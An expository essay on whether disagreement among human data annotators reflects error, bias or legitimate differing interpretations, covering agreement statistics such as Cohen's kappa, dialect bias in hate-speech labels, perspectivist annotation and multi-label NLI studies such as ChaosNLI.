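# Annotator disagreement as a sign of bias or of differing interpretations: the evidence for each reading

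## Disagreement, error, bias and interpretation

Annotation means labelling texts by hand so that software can learn from the labels or researchers can test software against them. An annotator reads an item, such as a comment or a pair of sentences, and gives it a category (offensive or not offensive, for example) or a score (perhaps from one to five). The developers of a content filter train it on thousands of these labels, then check its output against labels they held back. Training and testing both usually rely on one "gold" label per item, as Plank (2022) points out in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*.

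Projects nonetheless ask several people to label the same item. One reason is to check the work. Artstein and Poesio (2008) reason in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if different annotators produce consistently similar labels, they have probably understood the guidelines in the same way and will go on applying them consistently. Often several people label a small shared sample, the project measures how well they agree, and single annotators label the rest. The other reason is that with five labels on an item, one person's mistake need not decide the outcome.

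Someone then has to combine the five labels into one, a step called aggregation. A survey of published datasets, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), found that 34% used a majority vote and 14% had a person settle the label by hand. For 46%, the creators did not clearly explain their method. A majority vote gives an item the same label whether the annotators split three to two or all five agreed.

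### One message, four histories

Suppose five annotators see the message "You a fool for that one" without the surrounding thread or any information about who wrote it. Three call it offensive and two do not. This split could have several quite different causes.

Two of the five annotators may have made a mistake. In that case, all five read the message as an insult and meant to mark it as one, but two pressed the wrong key late in a long session. If those two saw their labels again, they would correct them, and the vote would be unanimous.

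The annotators may instead have reacted to the grammar. "You a fool", without "are", is ordinary African American English, but three annotators who do not speak the dialect might hear the missing verb as coarse, even if they would have accepted "You're a fool for that one". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found evidence of such penalties when they compared the estimated dialect of tweets in two widely used datasets with the tweets' labels. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one dataset (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35). When the researchers told new annotators a tweet's probable dialect, fewer of them said that an African American English tweet could offend somebody.

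In another version, the annotators are all attentive and none of them minds the grammar, but they imagine different scenes. Three picture a stranger jeering, and two picture a friend laughing at a good prank. The words alone support both readings, since "a fool for that" can be a compliment.

Finally, all five may picture the same scene, a friend being slightly rude, and agree on how rude it is, but label it differently because three count any rudeness as offensive and two keep the word for something worse. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a measurement model that accounts for this difference. It gives each rater a "severity" number for how high their threshold for "hateful" is, separate from the number for how hateful the comment is.

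In every case, the dataset records three annotators who said "offensive" and two who did not. Five annotators make ten pairs, of which four agree (three pairs in the first group and one in the second), so the agreement on this item is 0.4 whatever caused the split.

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 papers, sort the sources of disagreement into three groups. Some sources lie in the text, such as ambiguous wording, missing context or noisy input. Others lie in the task, such as vague instructions, the screen layout, the order of the items, or a fine-grained scale where a yes-or-no question would have been enough. The rest lie in the annotator, and include personality and moral values, group attributes such as age, race and politics, and inconsistency, including hasty labels from people trying to maximise their pay. Xu and Jurgens concede that real cases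 do not always fit into one group. The same text can be clear under one task and ambiguous under another, and the two readings of the prank message require both an ambiguous sentence and readers inclined to hear it differently. They also mark each source as systematic or random, because a model can learn systematic patterns but not noise. This distinction is useful for building models but does not settle whether a pattern is legitimate, since the dialect penalty and the stricter threshold are both systematic and most people would object only to the dialect penalty.

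### Three names for a different label

An annotation error is a label that an annotator gives for an invalid reason, such as a slip or a misread instruction, and would withdraw on review. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) test for such errors by asking annotators to explain their labels and return to them at least a month later. They count a label as an error when the people who chose it now reject their own explanations. The test is narrow because an annotator who still misreads the instructions will approve the label again.

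Annotator bias is a systematic departure of an annotator's labels from the standard the task sets. The departure has to recur in the same direction on the same kind of item, so one harsh label on one tweet is not enough. If the task sets no standard, labels cannot be biased in this sense.

A differing interpretation is a reading of the text, or of the question, that the annotator stands by and that the task allows. Plank uses a wider term, "human label variation", for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold.

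Asking annotators to reconsider their labels helps identify errors. It is much less useful for distinguishing bias from interpretation, because an annotator who penalizes a dialect may defend the label as firmly as one who took a remark as a joke. That distinction depends on whether the label fits what the project asked for.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, everyone must apply one stated rule, whatever they think of it. A social media company needs such labels to train a filter on its own content policy. The rule can be long; in 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used. In descriptive annotation, each person gives their own judgement, much as in an opinion survey. In the paper's example prompts,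 prescriptive annotators judge whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech, while descriptive annotators answer "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"

The right term for the labels on the prank message depends on the prompt. Suppose the rule is "mark every insult, however mild, and hold all dialects to the same bar", and each annotator labels many similar items the same way they labeled this one.

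| What lay behind the split | Under the written rule | Under "Do you personally find this offensive?" |
|---|---|---|
| Two people hit the wrong key | Error | Error |
| Three people penalise the dialect | Bias | An honest answer; bias only against some further standard, such as equal treatment of writers |
| Three hear a jeer, two a compliment | Interpretation, unless the rule settles doubtful tone | Interpretation |
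| Three count mild rudeness, two do not | Bias in the two who let mild insults pass, if they understood the rule | Interpretation |

The dialect case is awkward because annotators in a descriptive project reported their feelings, as asked, yet a filter trained on their answers would remove more posts by Black writers. The annotators made no error by the terms of the question, so a developer who objects to the filter is using a standard that they were not asked to apply.

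Actual instructions don't fit either column exactly. No guideline covers every case, and Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for personal judgement. A prescriptive task therefore still permits differing interpretations of cases its guidelines don't settle. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in a prescriptive task as a call to action, because either annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. In a descriptive task, disagreement may be what the project wanted to capture or it may be error, and the two are hard to tell apart without a specified true label. They add that most datasets have aimed at neither design. If a dataset's creators only asked "is this hateful?", it may be impossible to say whether the task allowed a given label.

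### What an agreement score measures

Most projects report disagreement as a single number, inter-annotator agreement, which is the rate at which different annotators give the same item the same label, usually corrected for chance. The correction matters because two people who label at random from two equally likely categories will agree half the time. If 95% of the items belong to one category and both annotators guess in that proportion, they will agree on 90.5% of the items.

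The best-known corrected score for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items to which both annotators gave the same label. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. The numerator is the agreement the two reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

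Suppose annotators A and B label 100 messages and agree on 80, calling 40 offensive and 40 not offensive. The other 20 can be divided in different ways between messages that only A calls offensive and messages that only B does.

| Pattern | Only A says "offensive" | Only B says "offensive" | Pₒ | Pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All one way | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

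When the disagreements split evenly, each annotator calls 50 messages offensive. The probability that both say "offensive" by chance is 0.5 × 0.5, and the probability that both say "not offensive" is the same, so Pₑ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Kappa is then 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. When A says "offensive" in every disagreement, A calls 60 messages offensive and B calls 40. Pₑ is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and kappa is 0.32 / 0.52, or about 0.62.

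The two pairs of annotators disagree in very different ways. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all twenty would go in the same direction about twice in a million tries, so the second pair's disagreements are systematic. The first pair's need not be, though A might be harsh on one dialect and B on another, with the totals cancelling out. Kappa is nearly the same for both pairs but, oddly, slightly higher for the second. On a popular scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, the first pair's 0.60 is the top of "moderate" agreement, while the second pair's 0.62 is "substantial".

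The effect grows when agreement is lower. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, work an example with 65 agreements in 100. Kappa is 0.27 when the 35 disagreements split 15 and 20 between the two directions, and 0.418 when all 35 go in the same direction. They call this "the bias problem", but by "bias" they mean only that the annotators' label totals differ. Artstein and Poesio compute chance agreement a second time from the two annotators' pooled totals, and define annotator bias as this pooled figure minus Cohen's chance agreement. In the 100-message example, the pooled figure is 0.50 for both patterns. Cohen's is 0.50 for the even split and 0.48 for the one-way pattern, so the statistical bias is zero for the first and 0.02 for the second. The 0.02 measures a difference between A and B and can't be used to tell which of them, if either, is out of line with the task.

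A high score does not rule out bias either. Artstein and Poesio remark that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can themselves produce high agreement. Sachdeva and Boudol found a related problem when nine language models rated comments on a five-step question about violence. The models agreed well (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa), but the steps of the scale did not work in their intended order. A low score is just as hard to interpret because, according to Xu and Jurgens, scores of this family conflate ambiguity in the items with unreliability in the annotators. Artstein, in a handbook chapter, recommends looking beyond the overall coefficient for patterns in the disagreements. In the 100-message example, the direction of the 20 disagreements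 is enough to reveal the one-way pattern but not to explain it.

### Why labels alone cannot establish bias

Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 messages, and A calls 60 offensive while B calls 40. If the correct count under the task's rule is 60, B is too lenient; if it is 40, A is too harsh; and if it is 50, each may be off by ten. If the task instead let annotators set their own threshold, A is stricter than B but neither is biased. The labels are consistent with all four accounts. More labels from A and B would make the pattern more certain but would not favour one account over another, because bias is a departure from a standard and the labels do not include that standard.

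Researchers who find bias therefore have to supply a standard from outside the labels, and careful ones say so. Sap and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another, and add that checking this would take a deep understanding of social and cultural norms. The assumption is reasonable and few readers would dispute it, but without it the correlations between dialect and labels would not show bias. Models that estimate each annotator's reliability also need a standard, and they commonly assume that each item has one true label.

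The name given to a statistical quantity can suggest either bias or a differing interpretation. Rasch models, which come from psychological and educational testing, place people and test items on a common scale, and a person's number is traditionally called their "ability". *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applies such a model to hate-speech labels but calls the number "tendency" because it assumes no ground truth. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) calls the corresponding term for a rater "perspective", with "severity" in brackets. The arithmetic is the same under either name, but "severity" suggests an examiner who marks too hard, while "perspective" suggests a person with a point of view.

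The definition of a differing interpretation has the same gap, because it too depends on what the task allows. A stable pattern in someone's labels is evidence against random noise, but it supports bias and interpretation equally. Plank questions the usual notion of reliable data, which assumes that labels follow a given standard, by asking "which standard?" If a project never wrote one down, researchers tend to judge its annotators by whichever reading they took as the default, and they disagree about which reading that should be.

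## The arguments for each reading

Researchers who treat disagreement as bias or error think of annotation as measurement of a single correct value, so if two annotators label the same message differently, at least one of them is wrong. Other researchers reply that a text can have two correct readings. Still others don't choose between these views until they know what question the annotators answered and what the labels are for.

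### Disagreement as bias or error

The measurement argument starts from the premise that each item either has or lacks the property being labeled. Conflicting labels for the same item therefore cannot all be right. Wrong labels lead to worse models and misleading test scores, so a project should find them and correct them or leave them out.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, add that wrong labels are more dangerous when they follow a pattern. One of their examples is the word "Yeah" in conversation, which can signal agreement or serve as a backchannel, showing that the listener is still following. Suppose half the instances are of each kind and intonation distinguishes them. An annotator who knows the difference but mislabels one instance in five at random still produces useful training data. With enough data, a model can learn the intonation rule,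 because the errors have no pattern, and label new cases correctly. It would score only 80% against this annotator's labels, which understates its accuracy. Now suppose the annotator marks every "Yeah" as agreement. The model learns to do the same and scores 100% against the annotator's labels while getting half the cases wrong.

To measure this effect, Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items whose correct labels they knew. Each item had one feature with five possible values, and one of five correct labels. They corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, trained a neural network on 2,000 items, and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones. They varied the strength of the link between feature and label, and they varied the amount of corruption so that kappa ranged from 0 to 1.

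When labels were corrupted at random, the network did better against the correct labels than the usual test indicated. When the simulated annotator overused the rarest label, the usual test overstated the network's performance once kappa fell below a certain point. That point was about 0.55 when the link was very strong, within the range computational linguists then tolerated (0.67 to 0.8) when it was strong or moderate, and could be above 0.8 when it was weak. The simulation assumes a correct label from which annotators systematically depart, so it cannot show that real texts have one. Reidsma and Carletta mention that human coders sometimes diverge enough to raise doubt about this.

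Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, also want clean labels but attribute disagreement to hard items. In their model, everyone agrees on easy items, and each annotator in effect flips a coin on hard ones. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items in two equally common categories and agree on 900, which gives a kappa of 0.8. Under the model's assumptions, kappa estimates the share of easy items, so about 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The two annotators would agree by chance on half the hard items, so about 100 of the 900 agreed labels, or 11%, are due to chance. Five annotators would all agree by chance on only one hard item in sixteen. If five annotators were unanimous on 660 items out of 1,000, kappa would probably be about 0.64, which many projects would reject as too low, yet at least 95% of the 660 would be easy items (with 95% confidence).

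Beigman Klebanov and Beigman conclude that researchers should test models only on items where the annotators agreed, and should report how much noise probably remains. They would leave the hard items to linguists, because the current theory of the task cannot determine the correct label. They also warn of "hard case bias". Hard items tend to resemble one another, so a model trained on them can learn a false pattern and then misjudge easy items.

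The model's weak point is its assumption that annotators label hard items as if by flipping a coin. The model's inventors call this a simplification and support it with an earlier project in which annotators, asked again after four to eight weeks, withdrew some of the metaphors they had marked. The assumption would be wrong for an annotator who gave a hard item the same label both times for the same reason.

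Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, use the word "bias" more widely. They attribute some label bias to bored or distracted annotators, and some to annotators who do not know the writer's social norms and mistake banter for hate speech. But they also include systematic disagreement between informed, well-meaning annotators. In their example, one annotator always labels "social" in "social media" as an adjective, and another, who hears the phrase as a single fixed term, always labels it as a noun. Hovy and Prabhumoye consider this more of a problem than carelessness, yet grant that neither annotator is wrong. These views are compatible because they define bias as a mismatch between the ideal and actual distributions of labels, which need not be anyone's fault. They cite a 2014 paper by Plank and colleagues to show how such bias arises. Plank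 cites the same paper as evidence that plausible variation is common.

### Whether the majority may set the standard

Projects that correct wrong labels usually identify them by majority vote, which can be more accurate than relying on one annotator. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no item right, and they err independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 32% of the time, less often than a single annotator. Extra votes also add little if all five misread a dialect for the same reason, because their errors are not independent.

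Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue that the reverse case does occur, on items so complex that most raters get them wrong and the real experts are a minority. They also cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none matched the majority on more than 89% of the images. They conclude that the majority label represented few of the raters well, or none. This objection is weak for a diagnosis, because a patient wants the correct answer, and 13 fallible doctors whose majority was always right could have produced the same figures. It is stronger for a label of offensiveness, where a developer may need to know how many people would object.

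Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, object to blaming disagreement on "biased or inept annotators". They trace this habit partly to a confusion between two meanings of "bias". In statistics, an estimate is biased if its expected value differs from the true value, whereas in ordinary speech a biased person is prejudiced against a group. If a project takes the average label as the truth, an annotator far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, and people can easily mistake that for prejudice. Suppose four of the five people who read the prank message did not know African American English and the fifth had grown up speaking it. Any prejudice would be in the average label, but the fifth annotator would be the statistical outlier.

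Kapania and colleagues reported in a 2023 review that machine learning practitioners mistook differing interpretations for errors. The practitioners treated diversity among annotators as variability to correct, and could not tell minority opinions from failures to follow instructions. Projects also seldom recruit people for their lived experience, so disagreement that comes from it looks like poor work.

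These objections apply only when a project automatically treats the majority's answer as correct. Some projects have another standard, such as a biopsy that later settles the diagnosis or a written rule that plainly covers the post. An annotator who departs from that standard is wrong, however many others agree with them.

### Disagreement as interpretation

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reached the opposite view while collecting labels for medical texts. They showed online workers sentences with two highlighted terms and asked whether the relation between them was, for example, "treats", "causes" or "side effect". Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers disagreed about another sentence, which stated that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT in World War II to control the insects that carry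 typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not have mattered, but someone reading quickly may see no connection between the two terms.

The argument for differing interpretations is that some sentences have several reasonable readings, and the spread of labels shows which sentences these are. Forcing annotators to agree discards this information. One method based on this argument replaces the single correct label with a score. It represents the labels on a sentence as a vector of vote counts, and defines the sentence's clarity as the highest cosine between that vector and the vector for any one label. Five votes for one label give a clarity of 1, while a split of three to two gives 3/√(3² + 2²), or about 0.83. Unclear sentences then count for less when a model is trained and tested.

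Aroyo and Welty also criticize longer guidelines, the usual response to disagreement. They say that guidelines do raise agreement, but by making annotators choose labels they may not believe. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky "came here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital. The guidelines for a 2002 project required annotators to record her as located in the capital, although on one clear reading she had left it. Using experts did not solve the problem either. Medical experts marked one disease as the cause of another in a sentence that mentioned only a "relationship" between them, because they already knew about the causal link. Across all the relations, the crowd's accuracy was 0.81 and the experts' was 0.79. To calculate these figures, Aroyo and Welty still had to treat some answers as correct.

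Plank's concept of human label variation extends the argument beyond hard sentences. It covers ambiguity in the item, uncertainty in the annotator, real differences of opinion and questions with several correct answers. Plank assumes that people usually give their best judgement. She accepts a single truth for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether "learn" is a verb or whether an image contains a bird. (Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which people disagreed even about birds, because some did not count a picture of a bird as a bird.) She objects that the field also assumes a single truth for questions such as "Is this comment toxic?", and usually merges the labels or discards the items that people disagreed on. She would rather developers train models on the separate labels and test them against the whole spread of answers.

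### When a perspective is a prejudice

An annotator might always mark insults against one ethnic group as harmless. Those labels would be sincere and stable, and other people would give the same ones. If those qualities make a perspective, then prejudice is a perspective too. The case is realistic, since a 2022 study led by Maarten Sap found that annotators with more racist attitudes rated anti-Black posts as less toxic. Plank's definition excludes such labels only if they are not "plausible", and she does not say who decides that. She lists separating errors from signal as an open problem, but even a perfect solution would leave these labels in the data, because sincere prejudice is not an accidental error.

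Aroyo and Welty do remove annotators they consider low quality, meaning those who keep disagreeing with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that annotators aren't penalized for being assigned them, and they report that their measures are more than 90% effective at finding poor workers. The rule makes sense for catching people who click at random, but it can't catch a shared prejudice, because prejudiced annotators agree with one another. It could also remove the only annotator who knows the dialect used in a sentence.

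Cabitza and colleagues distinguish two forms of perspectivism, and the objection affects them differently. Weak perspectivism collects many labels for each item but may still merge them, by a weighted vote or after a discussion. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training and testing. The simplest way is to copy each item once per label, so the training data would contain three copies of the prank message labelled offensive and two labelled not offensive. Under weak perspectivism, a vote can overrule a prejudiced minority, but it can also overrule a well-informed one, whereas strong perspectivism keeps the labels of both. If three of the five annotators were penalising the dialect, a model trained on the copies would learn to give such messages about a 60% chance of being offensive.

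Cabitza and colleagues list perspectivism's drawbacks as the cost of more raters, the lack of suitable methods and the difficulty of validating a model without a single truth. They leave prejudice off the list and treat it as a point in perspectivism's favour. They argue that if a project keeps the labels separate, researchers can group annotators who label alike and look for biases that a merged label would have hidden. They are right, but grouping the labels on the prank message might show only that three people react to the dialect and two do not. It would not show which group was biased, so perspectivists need an outside standard too. Cabitza and colleagues also concede that some divergent labels come from "errors, inattention or negligence", and they ask for research on when, if ever, these can be separated from subjectivity.

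Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, replies that identifying discrimination doesn't amount to fighting it. By tagging variations, perspectivists make discrimination "visible, measurable and computable", but this may not change the model or how the annotators' employer behaves. He also accuses them of mistaking sincerity for truth. Aroyo and Welty are open to this charge because they write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Their practical case doesn't depend on that claim, since the sentence about DDT can be unclear about whether antibiotics treat typhus even though there is a fact of the matter.

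Valette's most original argument is that annotators' working conditions can produce variation that perspectivists then record as diversity. Annotation is repetitive, badly paid work that people do alone, often on disturbing material, and an annotator may be tired, hungry or worried about the future. Detailed tasks make this worse because they require more decisions. Valette would ask for fewer and more considered judgements about larger units of text. For hate speech, a researcher might collect all the tweets of someone known to post hate speech regularly, so that nobody has to classify them one at a time.

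He gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. Much of it should look like random error, since a tired person will not mislabel the same item every time. But poor conditions can also produce stable habits. Someone paid by the item may learn to choose the middle of every scale, and would still do so a month later.

Perspectivists have some ways to detect careless work. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using control items so clear that no reasonable person could disagree about them, checking how long annotators take, and checking whether they agree with their own earlier labels. These checks do not penalise annotators for holding minority opinions, but for the same reason they do little to detect sincere prejudice, unless the control items happen to test for it. To exclude that prejudice, the people running a project have to say which opinions they will accept.

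### Letting the task decide

On the conditional view, whether disagreement is bias or interpretation depends on what annotators were asked to do, as with the prank message. The people who need the labels decide what to ask. Röttger and colleagues state this view most clearly in their distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation, which they tested by giving annotators the same posts under different instructions.

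Fleisig and colleagues point out that many tasks combine the two. Annotators may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", so the task allows some disagreement but also has wrong answers. They also describe a range of practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". A project that sets a community's norms should include the views of all its members, while one that labels medical records needs people with medical training. Knowledge from lived experience can also count as expertise. If only one of five annotators speaks a dialect, the choice of practice determines whether that person's answer counts the same as the others or matters most.

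Some advocates of clean labels accept part of this. Reidsma and Carletta advise analysts to consider how the data will be used. If a classifier will merge two categories, disagreement over which one applies does not matter. Hovy and Prabhumoye say that varied perspectives may be undesirable in a project with a well-defined, theoretically motivated way to annotate.

However, people can choose a purpose for the task to get the answer they want. A company that has already seen the three-to-two split on the prank message can justify removing the message by saying that the task always had a strict rule and that the two dissenters were biased. If the company wants to avoid checking for prejudice, it can say that it only asked for opinions. Both explanations fit the labels, especially if the original instructions were vague.

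Fleisig and colleagues partly meet this objection by advising projects to decide on the limits of acceptable disagreement before labelling begins, state them openly, and document any filtering of annotators. Otherwise the vote sets the limits by default, and nobody can easily identify or challenge them. Writing down the purpose of the labelling stops a company from changing its account of that purpose afterwards, but the purpose can still be a bad one, since an explicit rule can treat a dialect as rude. The conditional view offers a way to judge whether annotators departed from a task, but not whether the task is fair.

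Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) divide interpretation more finely in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* They call an item ambiguous if it lacks information that a reader needs to judge it, and polyphonic if people can validly judge it in different ways. A post that contains a reclaimed slur is ambiguous when readers cannot tell who wrote it. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because its meaning is clear but people differ on whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. The prank message could be both, because readers may wonder whether it is a jeer or a compliment and may also disagree about how rude is too rude. The distinction is useful in practice because more context should resolve ambiguity but not polyphony.

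Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers on models of subjective judgement. None explicitly tested whether a model could recognise which kind of subjectivity an item involved, although a few compared results on items sorted by hand. The scheme Khurana and colleagues propose treats a call to exclude a group from society as having only one valid label, hate speech, so an annotator who disagreed would be wrong. The scheme is limited because its use of "valid" raises the same question as Plank's use of "plausible".

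Other recent papers measure differences between annotators without judging them. Xu and Jurgens conclude that fairness research in this area is still descriptive rather than normative, so researchers can report that a model serves one group worse without saying what each group is owed. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) measures bias in the models, specifically against people whose opinions or response patterns are in the minority, whatever their demographic group. On that measure, a model that predicts a prejudiced annotator badly has the same fault as one that predicts a well-informed dissenter badly.

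### What the studies should find

The positions lead to different expectations, though less often than their supporters suggest. The table separates random error from bias because the measurement view includes both.

| What researchers do | If the cause is random error | If the cause is bias | If the cause is interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 100 people about one text | One label well ahead, a few scattered others | Large camps if the bias is common | Large camps on some texts, however many people answer |
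| Ask the same person again later | The label often changes | The label stays | The label stays |
| Ask for reasons, then a review | The annotator withdraws the label | The annotator defends it, perhaps with a reason the task excludes | The annotator defends it with a reason the task allows |
| State a clearer rule | Little change | A gap remains among people who understood the rule | The gap narrows where the rule picks one reading |
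| Compare annotators' backgrounds and beliefs | No stable link | A link to prejudice or unfamiliarity | A link to knowledge, experience or values |

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's coin-flip model treats disagreement on hard items as random error, so people who split on a hard item should often change their own answers when asked again. If they keep their answers, the model is wrong, but bias and differing interpretations remain equally possible. A link between annotators' labels and their backgrounds doesn't settle the question either, because whether a belief counts as a prejudice or a value depends on the researcher's standard.

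Giving annotators clearer rules is a better test, provided that researchers look beyond the agreement score. On the measurement view, agreement should rise because annotators make fewer mistakes, whereas Aroyo and Welty expect it to rise because annotators suppress readings they still believe. A study that reports only higher agreement can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to ask the annotators afterwards whether they think the required label is correct, or compare the labels with a standard that the rules' author did not write.

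If the conditional view is right, the same people reading the same texts will disagree more when asked for their opinions than when given a rule. If they disagreed about as much either way, they would be applying their own standards to every task, and the project's stated purpose would explain little about their labels.

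## Many labels for the same text

If two of an item's five labels differ from the rest, a researcher can't tell whether those two annotators made mistakes or interpreted the text differently. A hundred labels should make this clearer, because occasional mistakes leave one label far ahead, while a second interpretation should account for a sizeable share of the labels.

Extra labels measure a disagreement more precisely but don't make it smaller. If everyone makes a mistake one time in five, a thousand labels will still divide about 800 to 200. If people effectively choose at random on hard items, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman assume, the labels will divide about 500 to 500, the same split that two equal groups would produce if they interpreted the text differently. To distinguish random choices from differing interpretations, researchers need further evidence, such as a finer scale or a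 record of how each person labelled many items.

Most of the work on this design uses natural language inference (NLI). An annotator reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether it makes a second, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Few NLI items involve prejudice, so an annotator's bias in this task is usually a habit of reading rather than a dislike of some group.

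### One peak or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, used a finer scale. They took 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider running from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They dropped 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread, so that a general leaning towards "true", which is one kind of annotator bias, would not count as disagreement.

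They reasoned that if disagreement is random error around one true value, the ratings should follow a single bell curve, which may be wide if the pair is hard. For each pair they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve. The other was a mixture, which could use as many curves as the ratings seemed to need. They then compared how probable each model made the ten ratings x₁ to x₁₀ that neither had been fitted to:

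single curve: Σᵢ log N(xᵢ; μ, σ²)

mixture: Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ N(xᵢ; μₖ, σₖ²)

N is the height of a bell curve with a given mean and variance, and wₖ is the share of ratings that curve k accounts for. Suppose half the raters give ratings around −1 and half around +1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. A single curve fitted to all the ratings peaks at 0, where there are almost no ratings, and the mixture makes a rating of +1 nearly three times as probable as the single curve does. Checking the mixture against the ten new ratings guards against one that only fits chance patterns in the old ones.

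For most pairs the mixture had no advantage over a single curve, so people agreed on one value apart from some scatter. For 20% of pairs the mixture had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and it rarely needed a third. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and in another, about whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

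Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call these legitimate disagreements, but the test shows only that they are not symmetrical noise around one value. It may also count some pairs whose annotators don't form distinct groups, because a lopsided distribution with one peak can require two bell curves to describe it, and ratings on a slider often pile up at one end. The analysis could also miss real disagreement if it treats people who correlate poorly with the rest as careless when they hold a minority reading.

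The researchers tested whether raters disagreed because they saw isolated sentences and imagined different surroundings for them. They made new pairs by changing one word in a Wikipedia sentence, and showed raters either the two words alone, the two sentences, or the whole paragraph with the changed sentence. Disagreement rose with context, from an average variance of 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The mixture's advantage over the single curve rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but barely changed for paragraphs (0.22).

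In one example, raters who saw only the words agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking", which is a "neutral" label. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many switched to "contradiction" and a smaller group stayed at "neutral". Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain the higher variance, but random errors from fatigue should not produce a second peak in the ratings. The result is some evidence against the view that more context resolves ambiguity, although the paragraph around a sentence may not contain the fact a reader needs.

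### A hundred labels per item

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) describes ChaosNLI, a dataset that uses the ordinary three labels but collects 100 annotations per item. Its main part consists of 3,113 items from two popular NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The researchers picked items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed.

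Two of these items had the same split in the old data, three votes for entailment and two for neutral. In the first, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral. In the second, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The new labels split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

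So the old disagreement about the headphones arose mostly from who happened to label the item. If 93% of people choose neutral, a group of five will produce that three-to-two result only about three times in a thousand. But each source dataset has about 10,000 development items, and the researchers were looking for split votes. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the selected items from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI.

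Carelessness probably does not explain the even split on the parachute. Applicants first had to label five easy items correctly, and 40% failed. Those who passed received some training and then began labeling. About one in ten of their items was a hidden test, an easy item on which over 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Anyone who scored below 75% on these tests, or missed four in a row, could not continue. The remaining annotators' scores settled at around 92%. Mistakes by people who get 8% of easy items wrong would not split them evenly on another item, unless that item were much more confusing.

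Guessing is harder to rule out because the instructions told annotators who felt uncertain to "just choose the best category". Annotators with no firm view had to pick a label, and the data do not distinguish those labels from confident ones.

Nie and colleagues also had 100 different people relabel a sample of 200 items from each source, and the new labels split in nearly the same way as the old ones. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of labels, which is 0 when distributions are identical, was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. An even three-way split would have been 0.38 and 0.30 away. The split is therefore reproducible, but two groups of 100 people flipping coins would also reproduce each other's result, as would two groups in which half the members share a bias. If half the workers on a website find "You a fool for that one" coarse because "are" is missing, a second hundred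 workers from the same site will divide over the message in the same way.

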